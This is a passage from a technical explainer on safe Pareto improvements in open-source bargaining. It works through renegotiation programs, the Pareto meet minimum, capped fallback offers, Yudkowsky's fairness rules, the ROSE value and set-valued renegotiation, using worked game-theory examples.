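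Punishment can still happen by accident. One of Bob's possible programs from earlier in the Scheduling Game chooses slot 1 if Alice's code is "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. If it compares the code literally, the same instruction inside a renegotiation program won't match. Alice would get 3 with the plain instruction and 0 with the wrapped one. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob submits this program, a 40% chance that he submits a stubborn renegotiation program whose function matches hers, and a 20% chance that he submits plain "always slot 2". The plain instruction then gives her 1.2 on average, and the wrapped one 0.4. If Bob's program checked the default inside hers, the wrapped one would give her 1.6. Bob would also gain, since he would get 1 instead of 0 when he gives way, but he would have to anticipate renegotiation programs when writing his own.

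A harder case arises when players deliberately ignore details. DiGiovanni notes that an agent might fear exploitation if it responds to fine-grained information about its counterpart, so it might consider only, for example, whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all. If Bob thinks that people who renegotiate also tend to make modest demands, he may demand more from all of them. By the earlier calculation for the Costly War game, demanding 60 instead of a safe 50 is better for him only if he thinks more than 10/11 of them will settle for 40.

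A player's willingness to renegotiate may also reveal private information. The two propositions assume that the players know each other's payoffs and each commit without seeing the other's choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when one player moves first, because its decision to use a renegotiation program could then act as a signal. A country that offers to replace war with a lottery might have a weaker army than it appears to, and a rival that draws this conclusion has good reason to demand more.

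The proof also keeps Alice's beliefs about Bob fixed while she compares her own programs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* therefore requires that each agent either considers its own choice negligible evidence about the other's or ignores such evidence. Two agents built the same way might not meet this requirement. If one notices that it is leaning towards a program, it could conclude that the other is leaning the same way, which could make renegotiating look better or worse.

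### Both sides must name the same improvement

The second proposition holds for any renegotiation function, so it gives Alice a reason to be willing to renegotiate, but not to choose one function over another. The programs renegotiate only if their functions return exactly the same outcome. A 70–30 lottery and a 69–31 lottery would both be far better than war, but if one side's function returns the first and the other's returns the second, the two sides fight. With more than two players, if even one function returns a different outcome from the rest, everyone gets the default outcome.

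In the Scheduling Game, suppose both defaults are stubborn, and each player can choose a function that moves them to slot 1, 2 or 3 when their demands clash. The players meet in that slot if their functions match, and otherwise miss each other and get nothing. This choice has the same payoffs as the original game, so it can fail in the same way. If each player is confident enough that the other will give way, Alice chooses the function for slot 1 and Bob the one for slot 2. Both renegotiation programs are optimal given the players' beliefs, but the players still don't meet. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the difficulty of agreeing on one of several SPIs the SPI selection problem.

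## Which fallback offers leave no reward for conflict

A fallback offer, an outcome that a party agrees in advance to accept in place of full conflict, can also fail because it is too generous. Suppose that in the Costly War game Alice demands 60 and announces that if the demands clash, she will settle for 45 each and leave the last 10 units unclaimed. Both sides would much prefer this to a war in which each loses 50. But Bob gets only 40 if he concedes to Alice's demand, and 45 if he also demands 60 and triggers the fallback. He therefore prefers to clash, and Alice gets 45 instead of 60.

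A fallback worth f to Bob gives him more than conceding does whenever Alice demands more than 100 − f. He gains from clashing with any demand above 55 if his fallback is worth 45, and with any demand above 80 if it is worth 20. Alice could tie the offer to her demand and give him exactly 40 when she demands 60. If he knew she would demand 60, he would then do equally well by clashing or conceding. But if there was any chance that she would demand less, he would do better to demand 60 himself.

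The limit that works whatever Alice demands is 0, which is what Bob would get by conceding everything. DiGiovanni's rule is that a party gives the other side no perverse incentive if it falls back only to outcomes that are no better for the other side than conceding everything.

### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues define this limit for any game. Let E be the set of efficient outcomes. The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) gives each player i what it gets in its least preferred efficient outcome:

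u_i^PMM = min over a in E of u_i(a)

Player i's Pareto meet projection (PMP) of an outcome a is the set of outcomes ã for which

u_i(ã) ≥ max(u_i^PMM, u_i(a)), and
u_j(ã) = max(u_j^PMM, u_j(a)) for every other player j.

The second line is the cap. Alice's PMP of a clash raises Bob to his PMM payoff if he would otherwise get less, and never raises him further. Her own payoff can be anything at or above her PMM payoff, because outcomes that are better for her do not reward Bob for clashing.

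In the Costly War game, the worst efficient outcome for either side is that the other takes the whole territory, so the PMM is (0, 0). In the Scheduling Game, each player's worst efficient outcome is to meet in the other's favourite slot, which is worth 1. The concert game, where the players get 4 and 1 from Bach and 2 and 2 from Stravinsky, shows that the PMM need not treat the players equally:

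| Game | Payoffs after a clash | PMM | Alice's PMP of the clash | Bob's PMP of the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly War | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | (x, 0), with x from 0 to 100 | (0, y), with y from 0 to 100 |
| Scheduling | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | (x, 1), with x from 1 to 3 | (1, y), with y from 1 to 3 |
| Concert | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | (x, 1), with x from 2 to 4 | (2, y), with y from 1 to 2 |

The PMM is usually wasteful. In the Costly War game, the two countries can reach (0, 0) by leaving the whole territory unclaimed. In the concert game, the players can reach (2, 1) with a lottery that gives Bach, Stravinsky and a missed meeting a one-third chance each. The PMM is for players who cannot agree on a better fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, such players will get at least their PMM payoffs.

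The benefit of the PMM depends on how bad conflict is. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both parties would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, the PMM rules annihilation out. But if a buyer and a seller walk away when they disagree about a price, each gets 0. Each would also get 0 from the worst price it could accept, so the PMM is no better than no deal.

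### Why a capped offer does not reward a clash

Suppose Bob is certain that his demand will clash with Alice's unless he concedes. The argument that her capped offer gives him no reason to clash has three steps:

1. Conceding leads to an efficient outcome, so it gives Bob at least his PMM payoff. In the Costly War game, he gets 100 minus Alice's demand, which is never below 0.
2. If the conflict would have left Bob below his PMM payoff, Alice's offer raises him to exactly that payoff. A clash is then no better for him than conceding.
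3. If the conflict would have left him above his PMM payoff, her offer leaves him where he was. For example, if war were worth 10 to Bob, the fallback would also give him 10. He might prefer to fight rather than concede everything, but he would have preferred that without the offer too.

The first step assumes that Alice's demand is efficient. Suppose she demands the whole territory and also a humiliating apology that lowers Bob's payoff by 10 without benefiting her. Conceding would leave him with −10, so he would rather clash and get 0. Alice can solve this problem by dropping the apology, but some parties may want to humiliate the other side for its own sake. In that case, the payoffs should include the value they place on the apology, and the PMM is lower.

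The cap does make a clash less bad for Bob. He now gets 0 instead of −50, so the confidence he needs to demand 60 rather than a safe 50 falls from about 91% to about 83%. DiGiovanni notes a related weakness in the original procedure: it offers the fallback to anyone who uses the right kind of program, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional, as described earlier, though its formal details still need checking.

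### Fairness without exploitation

The idea of limiting what the other side can gain from a disagreement is older than SPIs. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two agents who play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One agent considers (12, 12) fair, while the other insists on (11, 13). Accepting (11, 13) would give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness, but if the first agent refused to cooperate at all, both would lose a lot over a small disagreement.

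Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. The first agent could accept (10, 11), because the other agent then gets 11 instead of 12 and gains nothing by holding out. Each agent could prepare a series of such offers, for example (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number is its own payoff. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness should then be able to reach a compromise.

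A reader suggested doing the same with probabilities. The first agent could accept (11, 13) 80% of the time and otherwise refuse to cooperate, which gives the other agent 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly its fair payoff. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gives a version for dividing $10 when a refusal leaves both players with nothing. If the responder considers $5 fair and the proposer offers a smaller amount q, the responder accepts with probability

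p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The exponent makes p slightly smaller than the proposer's break-even value. A proposer who tries to keep $6 succeeds a little less than 5/6 of the time and gets about $4.98 on average. One who tries to keep $9 succeeds about 55% of the time and gets about $4.97 on average. Bob used the same rule earlier against a demand of 60 in the Costly War game, where he could accept more often because a refusal meant war.

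This rule corresponds to the fallback that Alice tied to her demand, with a small penalty added. Bob demands 50, so conceding to him is worth 50 to Alice, and he makes sure she gets slightly less than 50 if she demands more. The penalty is enough if everyone follows the rule, but some people may be easier to exploit. Suppose most responders accept a demand for $7 with 70% probability, so that it earns $4.90 on average. If more than one person in 14 instead accepts it with 90% probability, demanding $7 pays better than demanding $5.

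Yudkowsky suggests that this could explain why people punish low offers more harshly than the rule requires. In one set of experimental results, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and only 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who offered $3 therefore earned $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 for an even split.

In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a version with no penalty, in which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. If Alice thinks 60–40 is fair and Bob thinks 50–50 is, she gets 50, he gets 40 and 10 units go to waste. Each player's idea of a fair outcome is efficient, so each player gets at least its PMM payoff. If each player considers it fair to take everything, they get exactly the PMM.

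Under Armstrong's rule, a player's idea of fairness affects only what the other player gets. Alice could therefore lower Bob's share without losing anything herself, out of spite or by mistake, and she could threaten to do so. A small penalty for skewed claims prevents this but wastes a little more. Some waste appears unavoidable because, according to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining rule can both reach the Pareto frontier and give players no incentive to lie about their preferences.

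These proposals describe what happens when everyone uses the same procedure. Macé and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky's procedure guarantees the PMM in that case, but that he did not prove each player would choose to use it.

### What talking beforehand can guarantee

Economists found the same lower limit while studying how players talk before a game. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, found that such players need not reach an efficient equilibrium. But if they talk for long enough and their behaviour forms an equilibrium, each player gets at least the payoff from its worst efficient Nash equilibrium. Intuitively, a player heading for something worse could give way and accept the other's favourite agreement. In the Costly War game, every full division of the territory is an equilibrium, so the lower limit is 0 for each side, the same as the PMM. Santos proved similar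 results in 2000 for players who take turns to speak.

The guarantee depends on the players knowing each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that it fails when the players are rational but may have mistaken beliefs about each other, a weaker assumption that Rabin also studied. Such mistakes cause the clashes in the Costly War game, where the two sides also cannot talk before they commit.

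Rabin's later paper *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* explores how limiting negotiation to a set of equilibria that stand out can make the result more efficient. The same reasoning suggests how a cap on fallback offers could be raised. If Alice and Bob could both rule out demands above 60, the least that either could get by conceding would be 40, and a fallback of (40, 40) would never be better than conceding. But if even one player were willing to demand 90, the other would get only 10 by conceding and would again prefer the fallback.

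### Dividing the gains from the PMM

A capped fallback determines what happens after a clash, but not what players should demand in the first place. The random-order surplus extraction (ROSE) value, which the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed in 2022, is a rule for dividing the gains. It averages what the players would get if each had an equal chance of moving first. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe it as a bargaining solution that uses the PMM as the disagreement point.

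The two hot-dog sellers from the earlier example show how this works. If the first sells at the airport and the second at the beach, they earn 40 and 200 respectively. If they swap places, they earn 100 and 80. If both sell at the beach, they earn 50 and 100. They can also pay each other.

1. Suppose the first seller moves first and commits to the beach. Left alone, the second seller would also go to the beach and earn 100. The first seller pays it just enough to go to the airport instead. Together they earn 180, so the first seller keeps 80.
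2. The second seller then proposes the best arrangement overall, which is worth 240. It guarantees the first seller the same 80 and keeps 160.
3. Now suppose the second seller moves first and commits to the beach. The first seller could earn 50 there, so the second pays it just enough to go to the airport. Together they earn 240, and the second seller keeps 190.
4. The average is 65 for the first seller and 175 for the second.

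In this calculation, players who move second do what is best for themselves rather than carry out threats, and the first mover has to make cooperation at least as attractive to them as that option. This is why some threats have no effect. Suppose the first seller gets a button that destroys 60 of the second seller's earnings wherever that seller goes. Pressing it lowers what the first seller must pay by 60, but it also lowers their joint earnings by 60, so the first seller still keeps 80. The button would raise its owner's coco value, which counts threats, by 30. Diffractor proved that such buttons never change anyone's ROSE value, regardless of the number of players or the amount of damage the buttons can do.

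The result covers only damage that doesn't depend on how the target responds. Suppose the first seller could wreck the second seller's stall only if the second seller went to the beach. The second seller's best reply would then be to go to the airport and earn 80. When moving first, the first seller could keep 100 instead of 80, and its ROSE value would rise from 65 to 75. Threats like this still benefit the player who makes them, but a player's ROSE value can never exceed the most it could earn in the game without payments, so making the damage worse eventually stops helping.

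In the Costly War game, the side that moves first can demand the whole territory, since the other would rather concede than fight. The outcome is (100, 0) or (0, 100), depending on who moves first, and the average is (50, 50). Starting from the PMM of (0, 0) and dividing the gain equally gives the same result. The division doesn't change whether each side loses 50 or 1,000 in a war, because war affects it only if one side would rather fight than concede everything. If war were worth 20 to Bob, Alice could take at most 80 when moving first, and the division would be 40 for Alice and 60 for Bob.

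When the Pareto frontier is curved, the calculation uses imaginary payments between the players, which can put the starting point somewhat above the PMM. There may also be several solutions, in which case Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which one to choose.

### Removing the advantage of a worse war

The ROSE value and a capped fallback both use the PMM, but military strength affects them differently. In the earlier example, weapons that made war worse for both sides, but especially for Bob, raised Alice's share under Nash's formula from 50 to 60. Alice keeps this advantage under an SPI that replaces only the war and leaves demands unchanged, but she gains nothing from the weapons if the two sides bargain from the PMM.

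The table compares these methods, assuming as before that demands clash 10% of the time. In the second and third payoff columns, a clash gives each side 0 instead of leading to war.

| | War after a clash | Same demands, capped fallback | Demands based on the PMM, capped fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither side arms** | 40, 40 | 45, 45 | 45, 45 |
| **Only Alice arms** | 48, 28 | 54, 36 | 45, 45 |
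| **Both arm** | 36, 36 | 45, 45 | 45, 45 |

If the demands stay the same, both sides gain from the fallback in every row, which is the main argument for leaving bargaining power alone. Alice has no reason to refuse, even if she has armed and Bob has not, and the two sides don't have to agree on whether her weapons should count. Keeping demands the same also avoids two risks that DiGiovanni describes. Raising a party's demands could make conflict more likely, and lowering them could make that party easier to exploit.

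Bargaining from the PMM is not an SPI. If only Alice has armed, it gives her 45, less than the 48 she expects when a clash means war. She would refuse it unless she thought Bob would otherwise arm too. The two sides would also have to agree to use the rule, and Macé and colleagues note that Diffractor doesn't address how. The rule can also seem unfair. A baker with a fresh loaf and no other use for it would get about a cent from a customer, even if the ingredients cost a dollar, because the baker gains nothing by throwing the loaf away. To be sure of covering the cost, the baker would need the customer to commit before the baking starts.

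The case for removing the advantage is that neither side then has a reason to arm. If demands stay tied to the war that would have happened, Alice gains 9 by arming alone, and so does Bob. Both therefore arm, and although they avoid a worse war, they still pay for the weapons. If the weapons cost each side 5, both end up with 40 instead of 45. Both sides can also still use the weapons against anyone who has not agreed to a fallback. Before either side has armed, both would therefore gain by agreeing to bargain from the PMM, but a side that already has a lead may no longer want to.

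A party can still combine the two approaches. Bob could demand 50 whatever weapons Alice has, and offer a capped fallback in case she demands 60 anyway. If she accepts the fallback, a clash leaves them with 0 each instead of −60 and −80.

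## Coordinating when several safe improvements are possible

A cap on fallback offers limits what a player gives away, but the two sides still have to agree on what replaces a clash. If Alice's renegotiation program replaces war with a 60–40 split and Bob's replaces it with a 50–50 split, the two countries still fight, although either split would leave each at least 90 better off than war. Oesterheld and Conitzer identified this as the SPI selection problem, in which players who rank the available SPIs differently can fail to agree on any of them. Such disagreements were uncommon in the random games described earlier, but they are unavoidable in the Costly War game, because any two efficient replacements for war differ only in how much each country gets, so one is better for Alice and the other for Bob.

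Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggested that a player could comply with any SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. This is most attractive when every such SPI is far better than the default. For example, even if Bob took the whole territory, Alice would get 0 instead of −50. But if Bob expects her to comply, he will take everything. And if both players comply, someone still has to make a proposal. DiGiovanni and colleagues developed a procedure that doesn't require either player to accept whatever the other demands.

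### Accepting a set of outcomes

In conditional set-valued renegotiation, each player names a set of outcomes it would accept after a clash. If the sets overlap, the players' programs move to an outcome in the overlap, and otherwise they keep the outcome of the clash.

Suppose Alice accepts any improvement on war that gives Bob at most 40, and Bob accepts any that gives Alice at most 50. The best outcome that both accept is (50, 40), which leaves 10 units of territory unclaimed. Armstrong's rule gives the same result. The two sides still disagree just as much about fairness, but they now lose 10 units instead of fighting a war.

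Sets also let a player accept a modest improvement without giving up the chance of a better one. In the Scheduling Game, Alice might think Bob will probably refuse to meet in slot 1, her favourite. She can accept slot 1 together with outcomes that are worse for her and no better for Bob, such as slot 3. If Bob accepts slot 3 but not slot 1, she gets 1 instead of 0. If he accepts both, she gets 3.

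The programs also need a rule for choosing from the overlap. If Alice would give Bob at most 40 and Bob would accept anything better than war, the overlap contains every split from 60–40 to 100–0. A selection function picks one outcome from any such set. That outcome must be efficient within the set but need not be efficient in the game as a whole, as (50, 40) shows.

The main result also requires the selection function to be transitive. Let S be the original overlap, sel(S) the outcome the function picks from it, and S′ a set of added outcomes. If every outcome in S′ is at least as good for every player as sel(S), then sel(S ∪ S′) must also be at least as good for every player as sel(S). Transitivity rules out, for example, a function that picks (30, 40) from an overlap that also contains (60, 20), but switches to (60, 20) when (30, 50) is added. Bob would lose 20 because the players had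 added an outcome that was better for him and no worse for Alice. A function that picks the highest total payoff, with a fixed order for breaking ties, is transitive.

### Why the sets depend on each other

A fixed set forces a player to make the same offer to everyone. Suppose Alice accepts only an 80–20 split. She thinks Bob might be easygoing and accept anything better than war, or tough and refuse to give her more than 50. If she adds a 50–50 split to her set, she avoids war with a tough Bob. But with an easygoing Bob, the overlap now contains both splits, and the selection function might pick 50–50, leaving her with 30 less.

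She can avoid this disadvantage by making her set depend on Bob's. Her renegotiation function, RN_A, takes Bob's function and the default outcome as inputs and returns a set of outcomes that are at least as good as the default for both players. She could therefore add the 50–50 split only if Bob refuses 80–20.

But this rewards Bob for being tough, because he gets 50 by refusing 80–20 and only 20 by accepting it. Alice needs a way to add outcomes that help when the two sides would otherwise fight, without giving Bob a reason to refuse deals he would have accepted.

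### Adding the capped offer

The procedure's answer is to add the Pareto meet projection (PMP), which raises the other player to its PMM payoff at most. Alice's program works out what her original set would have led to against Bob's program, whether a deal or a clash. It then adds her PMP of that outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result the PMP-extension of her program. In the Costly War game, it adds the following:

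| Outcome with her original set | What Alice adds |
|---|---|
| War: −50, −50 | (x, 0), with x from 0 to 100 |
| 70, −10 | (x, 0), with x from 70 to 100 |
| 50, 40 | (x, 40), with x from 50 to 60 |
| 80, 20 | Nothing new |

The second row could arise from a lottery with an 80% chance that Alice gets the whole territory and a 20% chance of war. This row also shows why even a very modest addition should depend on what Bob does. If Alice always added (0, 0), the selection function might pick it over (70, −10) because Bob prefers it, and Alice would get 0 instead of 70.

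With the extension, Alice never adds an outcome worse for her than the one she would have reached. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes the PMM as the best point from which each player could still move to its favourite outcome without making the other worse off. Alice can move from (0, 0) to (100, 0) without making Bob worse off. Moving there from (10, 10) would make him worse off, so offering Bob 10 could conflict with her hopes of getting everything.

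### The procedure step by step

The full procedure is DiGiovanni and colleagues' Algorithm 2. Suppose Alice's default program demands 60 and Bob's demands 70. Each player is also stubborn about renegotiation. Her original set contains only (100, 0) and his only (0, 100), but both use the extension. Alice's program then does the following:

1. As in simple renegotiation, it checks that Bob's program uses the same procedure and works out the default outcome. The demands add up to 130, so this is war.
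2. It finds both sets. The original ones don't overlap and would lead to war, so Alice's extension adds every outcome (x, 0) and Bob's adds every outcome (0, y).
3. It finds the overlap, which contains only (0, 0).
4. It applies the selection function, which has only one outcome to choose, and plays Alice's part of it. If the sets hadn't overlapped, it would have played her part of the war.

Bob's program does the same, so both countries leave the territory unclaimed. Each gets 0 instead of −50, although neither has lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of a good compromise. Alice's program would lead to other results if Bob had a different set:

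| What Bob accepts after the clash | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|
| Only (0, 100), without the extension | −50, −50 |
| Only (0, 100), with the extension | 0, 0 |
| Any improvement that gives Alice at most 30 | 30, 0 |
| Any improvement on war | 100, 0 |

If both players use the extension, they therefore get payoffs of at least (0, 0). If either is more flexible, at least one player does better.

### What the theorem guarantees

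DiGiovanni and colleagues' third theorem gives conditions under which players would choose this procedure for themselves. The setting is the same as for simple renegotiation, with known payoffs, simultaneous choices and programs that can read each other. The theorem also makes four assumptions:

- **Continuous actions.** The players can adjust their actions finely enough that each PMP contains at least one outcome. Shared lotteries have the same effect.
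- **A common selection function.** Both programs use the same one, and it is transitive.
- **No punishment for using the procedure.** This is the earlier assumption about renegotiation programs, applied to the new procedure: a program that doesn't use it treats one that does exactly like the default inside it.
- **No punishment for the extension.** Each player is certain that if it extends its set, the other side will keep everything it would otherwise have accepted and add at most some outcomes from the extension.

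For Alice, the last assumption means that for every function Bob might use and every default outcome a,

RN_B(RN_A⁺, a) = RN_B(RN_A, a) ∪ V,

where RN_A⁺ is her extended function and V is some part, possibly empty, of what she added.

The theorem states that, under these assumptions, any subjective equilibrium that leaves a player below its PMM payoff can be turned into one that gives every player at least its own PMM payoff. The players' beliefs stay the same, however wrong they are.

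The proof begins by treating every program as one that uses the procedure. A program that never renegotiates is equivalent to one whose set is always empty, because by the third assumption nobody treats the two differently. It then compares Alice's original program with its extension against each program that she thinks Bob might submit:

- If Bob accepts nothing that she added, the overlap is the same as before, and so is her payoff.
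- If he accepts some of it and the original programs would have reached a deal, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both as that deal. A transitive selection function then picks something at least as good for her.
- If he accepts some of it and the original programs would have clashed, they now reach an outcome that is at least as good for both as the clash.

Alice therefore never expects to lose by extending her set, and neither does Bob. When both extend their sets, their PMPs always have one point in common. At that point, anyone who was below the PMM rises to it, and everyone else stays where they were. So the programs can't end at an outcome that gives someone less than the PMM, because the overlap would contain a better one.

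DiGiovanni and colleagues' fourth proposition describes the result as an SPI. If f turns the original programs p into extended ones, then for each player i,

U_i(f(p)) ≥ max(U_i(p), u_i^PMM).

Each player gets at least what the original programs would have given it, and at least its PMM payoff.

The theorem shows only that extending the set is at least as good for Alice as leaving it alone. To conclude that she will extend it, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players choose the larger set when they expect the same payoff either way. The assumption matters because Alice could instead add only her favourite part of the extension, (100, 0), and the same proof would show that this doesn't hurt her. If she did so and Bob added only (0, 100), they would fight.

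Alice has a stronger reason to add the rest if she thinks Bob might accept some of it but refuse (100, 0). She then strictly gains on average from the larger set, so the tie-breaking assumption is needed only if she is certain that Bob will either accept her favourite outcome or refuse everything she could add. DiGiovanni and colleagues also point out that a player who insists on adding only its favourite outcome can still use the full extension in the inner default program.

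### Do the players have to bargain over the selection function?

The selection function seems to bring back the original dispute, because it can determine how much each side gets. Suppose Alice accepts any improvement on war that gives Bob at most 40, and Bob accepts any that gives Alice at most 70. The efficient outcomes that both accept run from (60, 40) to (70, 30). A function that favours Alice picks (70, 30), and one that favours Bob picks (60, 40).

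DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this creates no new bargaining problem, because players can adjust their sets to the function. If the function favours Alice, Bob can lower his limit on her payoff from 70 to 60. The only efficient outcome left in the overlap is (60, 40), which is what he would have got from a function that favoured him. More generally, if the players reach an outcome under one function, they can reach it under any other by both narrowing their sets to that outcome.

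DiGiovanni and colleagues make the argument more precise by imagining that each player submits a separate program for every possible selection function. One player, chosen arbitrarily, names a function, and the others report theirs in turn. If they all name the same function, the programs they submitted for it run; otherwise, their default programs run. If each player expects the same results under every function, nobody has a reason to refuse the one the first player named. Agreeing on a function is then like agreeing on a programming language, in that the players have to match but don't care which one they use.

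The argument is weakest where it moves from the outcomes players can reach to the outcomes they expect. Bob can offset an unfavourable function, but he has to do so without seeing Alice's limit. If he lowers his limit on her payoff to 50, he still gets 40, but she gets 50 and 10 units go to waste. If he doesn't think of adjusting his limit, he gets only 30. A player who expects the other to adjust badly would therefore prefer a function that favours their own side, and the players would have a reason to bargain over which function to use.

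The dispute should still be much easier to settle than the original one. The theorem holds for every transitive selection function, so a player who concedes on the choice of function is still guaranteed its PMM payoff. The players already need a shared template so that their programs can recognise each other, and the template can include a selection function. But both programs must use the same function. If Alice's program acted on (70, 30) and Bob's on (60, 40), she would claim 70 and he would claim 40, and they would be at war again.

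### Three or more players

With more players, the programs look for outcomes that are in everyone's set, and the players' PMPs still share a point. DiGiovanni and colleagues say that adding players brings no qualitatively new challenges. This is true of the proof, which can treat all the other players as a single counterpart.

The procedure becomes more fragile when a third party is involved. Suppose Carol also claims part of the territory and a clash leads to a three-way war. Alice and Bob might both be willing to divide the land equally and leave Carol with nothing. If Carol's set contains only her favourite outcome and her extension, the only outcome in all three sets is the one that gives everyone 0. If she doesn't use the extension, the three sets have no outcome in common and all three fight. If her program doesn't use the procedure, Alice's and Bob's programs run their defaults, even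 though they could have renegotiated with each other.

The belief assumptions also become more demanding as the number of players grows, because Alice has to be certain that none of the others will punish her for extending her set.

### Why more rounds need not help

Leaving the whole territory unclaimed is wasteful, so the players might try to renegotiate again from (0, 0). DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that repeat the procedure for a fixed number of rounds, using each round's result as the default for the next. Their fifth proposition shows that, for any number of rounds, there are beliefs under which every round makes both players better off but their total gain above the PMM is as small as we like. The result applies to bargaining problems in which no two players can get their best payoffs at once.

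A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose there are ten rounds, and Alice is sure that Bob will raise his limit on her payoff by 9.9 in each round, up to 99. She can't get more than 99 from him. If she must offer some improvement each round, she has no reason to offer more than a tiny one, so she raises her limit on Bob's payoff by just 0.1 each time. She expects to end with 99 for herself and 1 for Bob.

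Bob has the same beliefs about her and does the same. After one round they each have 0.1, and after ten they each have 1. Neither learns anything useful from the other's tiny offers, because both chose their programs for all ten rounds before the first round began. Adding more rounds just lets them divide the same gain into smaller steps.

These beliefs satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since each player thinks the other will follow a fixed schedule and punish nobody. The PMM is therefore the most the assumptions can guarantee. This doesn't mean players will usually end up there. If Alice thought Bob might stop at a limit of 50 and refuse any deal that gave him less than 30, she would have a reason to offer more.

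### A gap in the argument

The assumption that nobody punishes the extension has proved harder to defend than it first appeared. The original defence was that Bob gains nothing by punishing Alice, because if his set stays the same, her extension adds no outcome that is better for him and worse for her than the one they would have reached.

Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the paper, pointed out that this defence is questionable because Bob's set doesn't have to stay the same. Alice's program offers the extension whatever Bob does, so he can refuse deals he would otherwise have accepted, knowing that a clash will be less bad for him.

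Suppose Bob's function looks only at whether Alice offers the extension. He can accept a 60–40 split, in which case she will insist on it, or he can refuse anything worse for him than 40–60. If he refuses, he thinks there is a 75% chance that she will yield and accept 40–60. Otherwise, she will stand firm, and they will have a war or, if both use the extension, (0, 0). His payoffs are:

| | Alice yields (75%) | Alice stands firm (25%) | Bob's average |
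|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob accepts 60–40** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Bob refuses, no extension** | 60 | −50 | 32.5 |
| **Bob refuses, both extend** | 60 | 0 | 45 |

If Alice doesn't offer the extension, Bob accepts 60–40 and she gets 60. If she offers it, he refuses, and she gets 40 by yielding or 0 by standing firm. Without the extension, Bob refuses only if he is at least about 82% confident that she will yield. With it, he needs only about 67% confidence, and his actual confidence lies between the two.

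The theorem still holds. Players who are certain that nobody will punish the extension have no reason to avoid it, but a sensible player might not be certain. The cap doesn't remove this problem. It ensures that Bob never prefers a clash to conceding if he knows that those are his only options, but here he is gambling that Alice will concede.

### Making the offer conditional

The proposed repair is for Alice to offer the extension only if Bob doesn't punish her for it. Her program can check this by running Bob's function twice, once on her original function and once on the extended one. If he accepts everything in the second case that he accepts in the first, she offers the extension, and otherwise she withdraws it.

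In the example, Bob accepts 60–40 from Alice if she lacks the extension and refuses it if she has it. Her program would detect this difference and use her original set. Refusing would then get him only 32.5, so he would do better to keep accepting 60–40. This would restore the original defence, because Bob could no longer gain by treating Alice worse for offering the extension.

The repair is still a proposal without a published proof. The 2025 conference version of the paper contains the unconditional offer, and DiGiovanni wrote in the 2026 research agenda that Algorithm 2 "should be reworked" because the offer invites exploitation. It is also unsettled how the programs would reach a definite answer if both players made conditional offers, since Alice's offer would depend on how Bob's set responds to it and his would depend on how hers responds.

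The repair also requires that Alice can check what Bob would have accepted if she hadn't extended her set. In a program game, she can do this by running his code. DiGiovanni notes that the existing results depend on agents being able to verify what others would have done in other circumstances, and plans to study whether some SPIs can work without this ability.

Even a perfect check is limited because it compares only how Bob treats Alice with and without the extension. He could refuse 60–40 from everyone because he expects most of the people he meets to offer an extension. With the payoffs above, this benefits him if more than 60% of them do. Alice's program would find that he treats her the same either way and would offer him the extension.

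## Whether agents would adopt safe improvements

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off as long as their demands stay the same. But parties choose their demands knowing that an SPI may protect them, and a high demand is less risky when a clash does less harm. Suppose that in the Costly War game Bob can demand 40, which he is sure to get, or 70, which he gets only if Alice yields. If she yields with probability p and a clash means war, demanding 70 gives him 70p − 50(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 40 when p is above 75%. If a clash instead leads to the PMM, where each side gets 0, demanding 70 is better for him on average when p is above about 57%.

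Suppose Bob thinks there is a 65% chance that Alice will demand 30 and a 35% chance that she will demand 60. His expected payoffs are:

| | A clash means war | A clash gives each side 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob demands 40** | 40 | 40 |
| **Bob demands 70** | 28 | 45.5 |

The fallback never hurts Bob, whichever demand he makes, but it changes which demand is better for him, so he asks for 70 instead of 40. If Alice is going to demand 60, she gets 60 without the fallback and 0 with it, so she has good reason to refuse to take part. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

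Making a clash less harmful can lead both sides to demand more, which can cancel the whole benefit to them. Suppose each side demands either 40 or 60, they clash if both demand 60, and they reach the equilibrium in which both choose at random. When a clash means war, each demands 60 about 18% of the time and they fight about 3% of the time. When a fallback replaces war and gives each side 0, each demands 60 a third of the time and they clash about 11% of the time. Each side expects exactly 40 in either case, because a demand of 40 always succeeds and both demands have the same expected payoff in this equilibrium. The fallback prevents every war but leaves neither side better off, though anyone else whom a war would have harmed still gains.

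### Keeping demands independent of the improvement

Alice worries that if she joins the SPI, Bob may demand more from her, whether or not he joins too. If he doesn't join, the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation deals with this worry. If he does join, he may demand more because a clash will be less bad for him. For this case, DiGiovanni suggests that Alice should take part only if her participation doesn't lead Bob to demand more, and offers two ways to make this condition precise.

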